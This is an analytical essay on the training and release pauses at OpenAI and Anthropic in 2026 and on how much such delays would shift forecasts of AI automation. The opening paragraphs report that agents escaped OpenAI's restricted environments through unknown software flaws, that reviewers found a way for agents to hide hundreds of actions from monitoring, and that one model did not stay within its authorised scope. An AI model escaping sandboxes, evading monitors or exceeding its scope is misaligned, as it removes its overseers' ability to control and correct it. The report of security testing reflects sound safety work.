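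The September pause was shorter and covered more. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and escaped through some of them. OpenAI made repairs and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It now trains these models without internet access. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security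 overhaul* (2026).

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI was also shelving a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Of these decisions, this is the clearest evidence of willingness to hold back a model, because OpenAI had already trained one that it could have sold. OpenAI still released other models, and by early December it was offering one called Sol 6.2 to outside developers, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

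Some of the burden will remain after the pauses end. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. If the same were true of all the compute in a run, a fixed budget would buy a sixth less training. At the recent growth in effective compute, about 15-fold a year, that would be a one-time delay of three and a half weeks, or nearly two and a half months at Cotra's slower rates. Staff are also expected to stop a job if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, so false alarms can now interrupt a run, as faulty chips do.

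### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The delay that attracted most attention came later and was not a response to an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay.

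The company had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the lost time.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, or whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one generation of models and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. One reply was that an insider would expose a fake pause. A sceptical blogger makes a related complaint in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that only Anthropic knows when it had meant to start and decides when its security is good enough.

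The same blogger provides the best evidence of an actual delay. Anthropic had already told investors, in the documents for its stock market listing, that it was delaying pre-training of a new base model by more than a month. It listed the delay among the risks to its business, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. The blogger also recalls a longer, earlier delay, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

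| Company | What it held back in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until late August, under two months |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
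| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

When one company paused, its rivals mostly kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and OpenAI widened access to Astra while Anthropic was delaying its pre-training. If the leading company stops for longer than its lead, the next company overtakes it, so the pause delays the frontier by no more than the length of the lead. Amodei puts the gaps between American laboratories at a few months at most.

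### How much time six weeks costs

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. However, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting median delay in dangerous capabilities at only two to three days. Eli Lifland, a member of the project, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The two estimates concern different delays, one to a company's next model and the other to dangerous capabilities. A company that starts a training run six weeks late may well release its next model weeks late and lose customers. But dangerous capabilities depend on research too, and research continues during the delay. A run that starts later can also use better methods, which is why training runs have an optimal length.

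The formula for that length gives a rough estimate of the loss when a run starts six weeks late but must still finish on the original date. With the growth rates Epoch AI used in 2025, a run planned for 8.6 months loses about 1% of its effective compute, which growth at recent rates makes up in two days. A run planned for four months loses 23%, which takes five weeks to make up. The loss therefore depends on the run's planned length, and Lifland's figure is near the low end of what is plausible.

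Anthropic has adopted a second measure as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the automation of AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delay is longer than for the pre-training pause because the wait applies to each new model. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that if this law took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that all these estimates are medians of very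 wide distributions.

Faster research could cancel out delays of this size. Tech Trenches reports that METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A company that stopped for six weeks and then progressed at double speed would be back on its old trend six weeks after resuming.

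### Promises to stop and calls to slow down

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. But it held back training later that year. The policy was therefore a poor guide to the company's decisions over a few weeks, though it may be more informative about what the company would do if pausing meant falling behind competitors.

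A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why a worried company might continue. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If a rival will build it anyway, stopping alone lowers the chance from 80% to 60%. They should welcome a joint slowdown, though, if it raises the chance above 80%. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly concludes that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less than several pausing together, in more than one country and with some way to check that they had stopped.

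In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics accused the signatories of being naive about China and of asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The second criticism is weaker than it sounds, for the reason the commenter gives.

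Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the case for pacing AI development at greater length in September. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. By 2026 he believed that AI was speeding up its own development, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democratic countries, then a global effort. He added that pacing did not mean halting training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei doesn't explain how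 he would find this out. Without a stated test, forecasters can't estimate when Anthropic would stop.

The American government has declined to slow AI development, and in late September President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". This could change, since Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. Tech Trenches reports that in October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that let the government ask a judge to halt a model only when facing an immediate disaster, with over 50 deaths or serious injuries or losses above $1 billion. Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for mandatory waiting periods.

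### What a year or two would do to a forecast

The delays so far are small compared with the disagreement between forecasts. Crox's aggressive and conservative settings for Davidson's model put full automation in 2026 and 2035 respectively. A six-week delay is just over 1% of that nine-year gap. Even if every company had lost a year at once, as Meta did, the delay would be only a ninth of it.

A coordinated slowdown could matter much more, because it would affect every leading company and so move the whole curve later. How much this changes the probability for a particular year depends on how steep the curve is. The table uses an invented forecast with a median at the end of 2029.

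| By the end of | No slowdown | One year lost | Two years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| 2029 | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 2030 | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| 2031 | 75% | 65% | 50% |

A two-year delay cuts the probability for 2029 from 50% to 10%. In Cotra's 2020 forecast, the probability rises by only about two percentage points a year between 2036 and 2050, so the same delay would lower it by about four points in that period. People with short timelines therefore have far more reason to think about willingness than people with long ones, although the delay moves the median by two years in both cases.

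If a forecaster gives the slowdown a 30% chance (also an invented figure), the probability for 2029 is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts need an adjustment of this kind because they leave out deliberate slowdowns. The record of 2026 is little help in estimating the chance of a slowdown. Companies have shown that they will stop for days or weeks when their own safeguards fail, but not that they would agree to stop together for years.

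A two-year slowdown can also delay progress by less than two years; if progress continues at half speed, the delay is one year. And if companies keep buying chips while they hold back training, they can resume with larger runs. With compute capacity growing 2.6-fold a year and effective compute normally growing 15-fold, a year without training or research would leave developers only about eight months behind, provided they could use all the new chips at once. If research on algorithms also continued at its usual pace, they would be about three months behind. For this sort of reason, Lifland wants limits on the compute used for AI research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.
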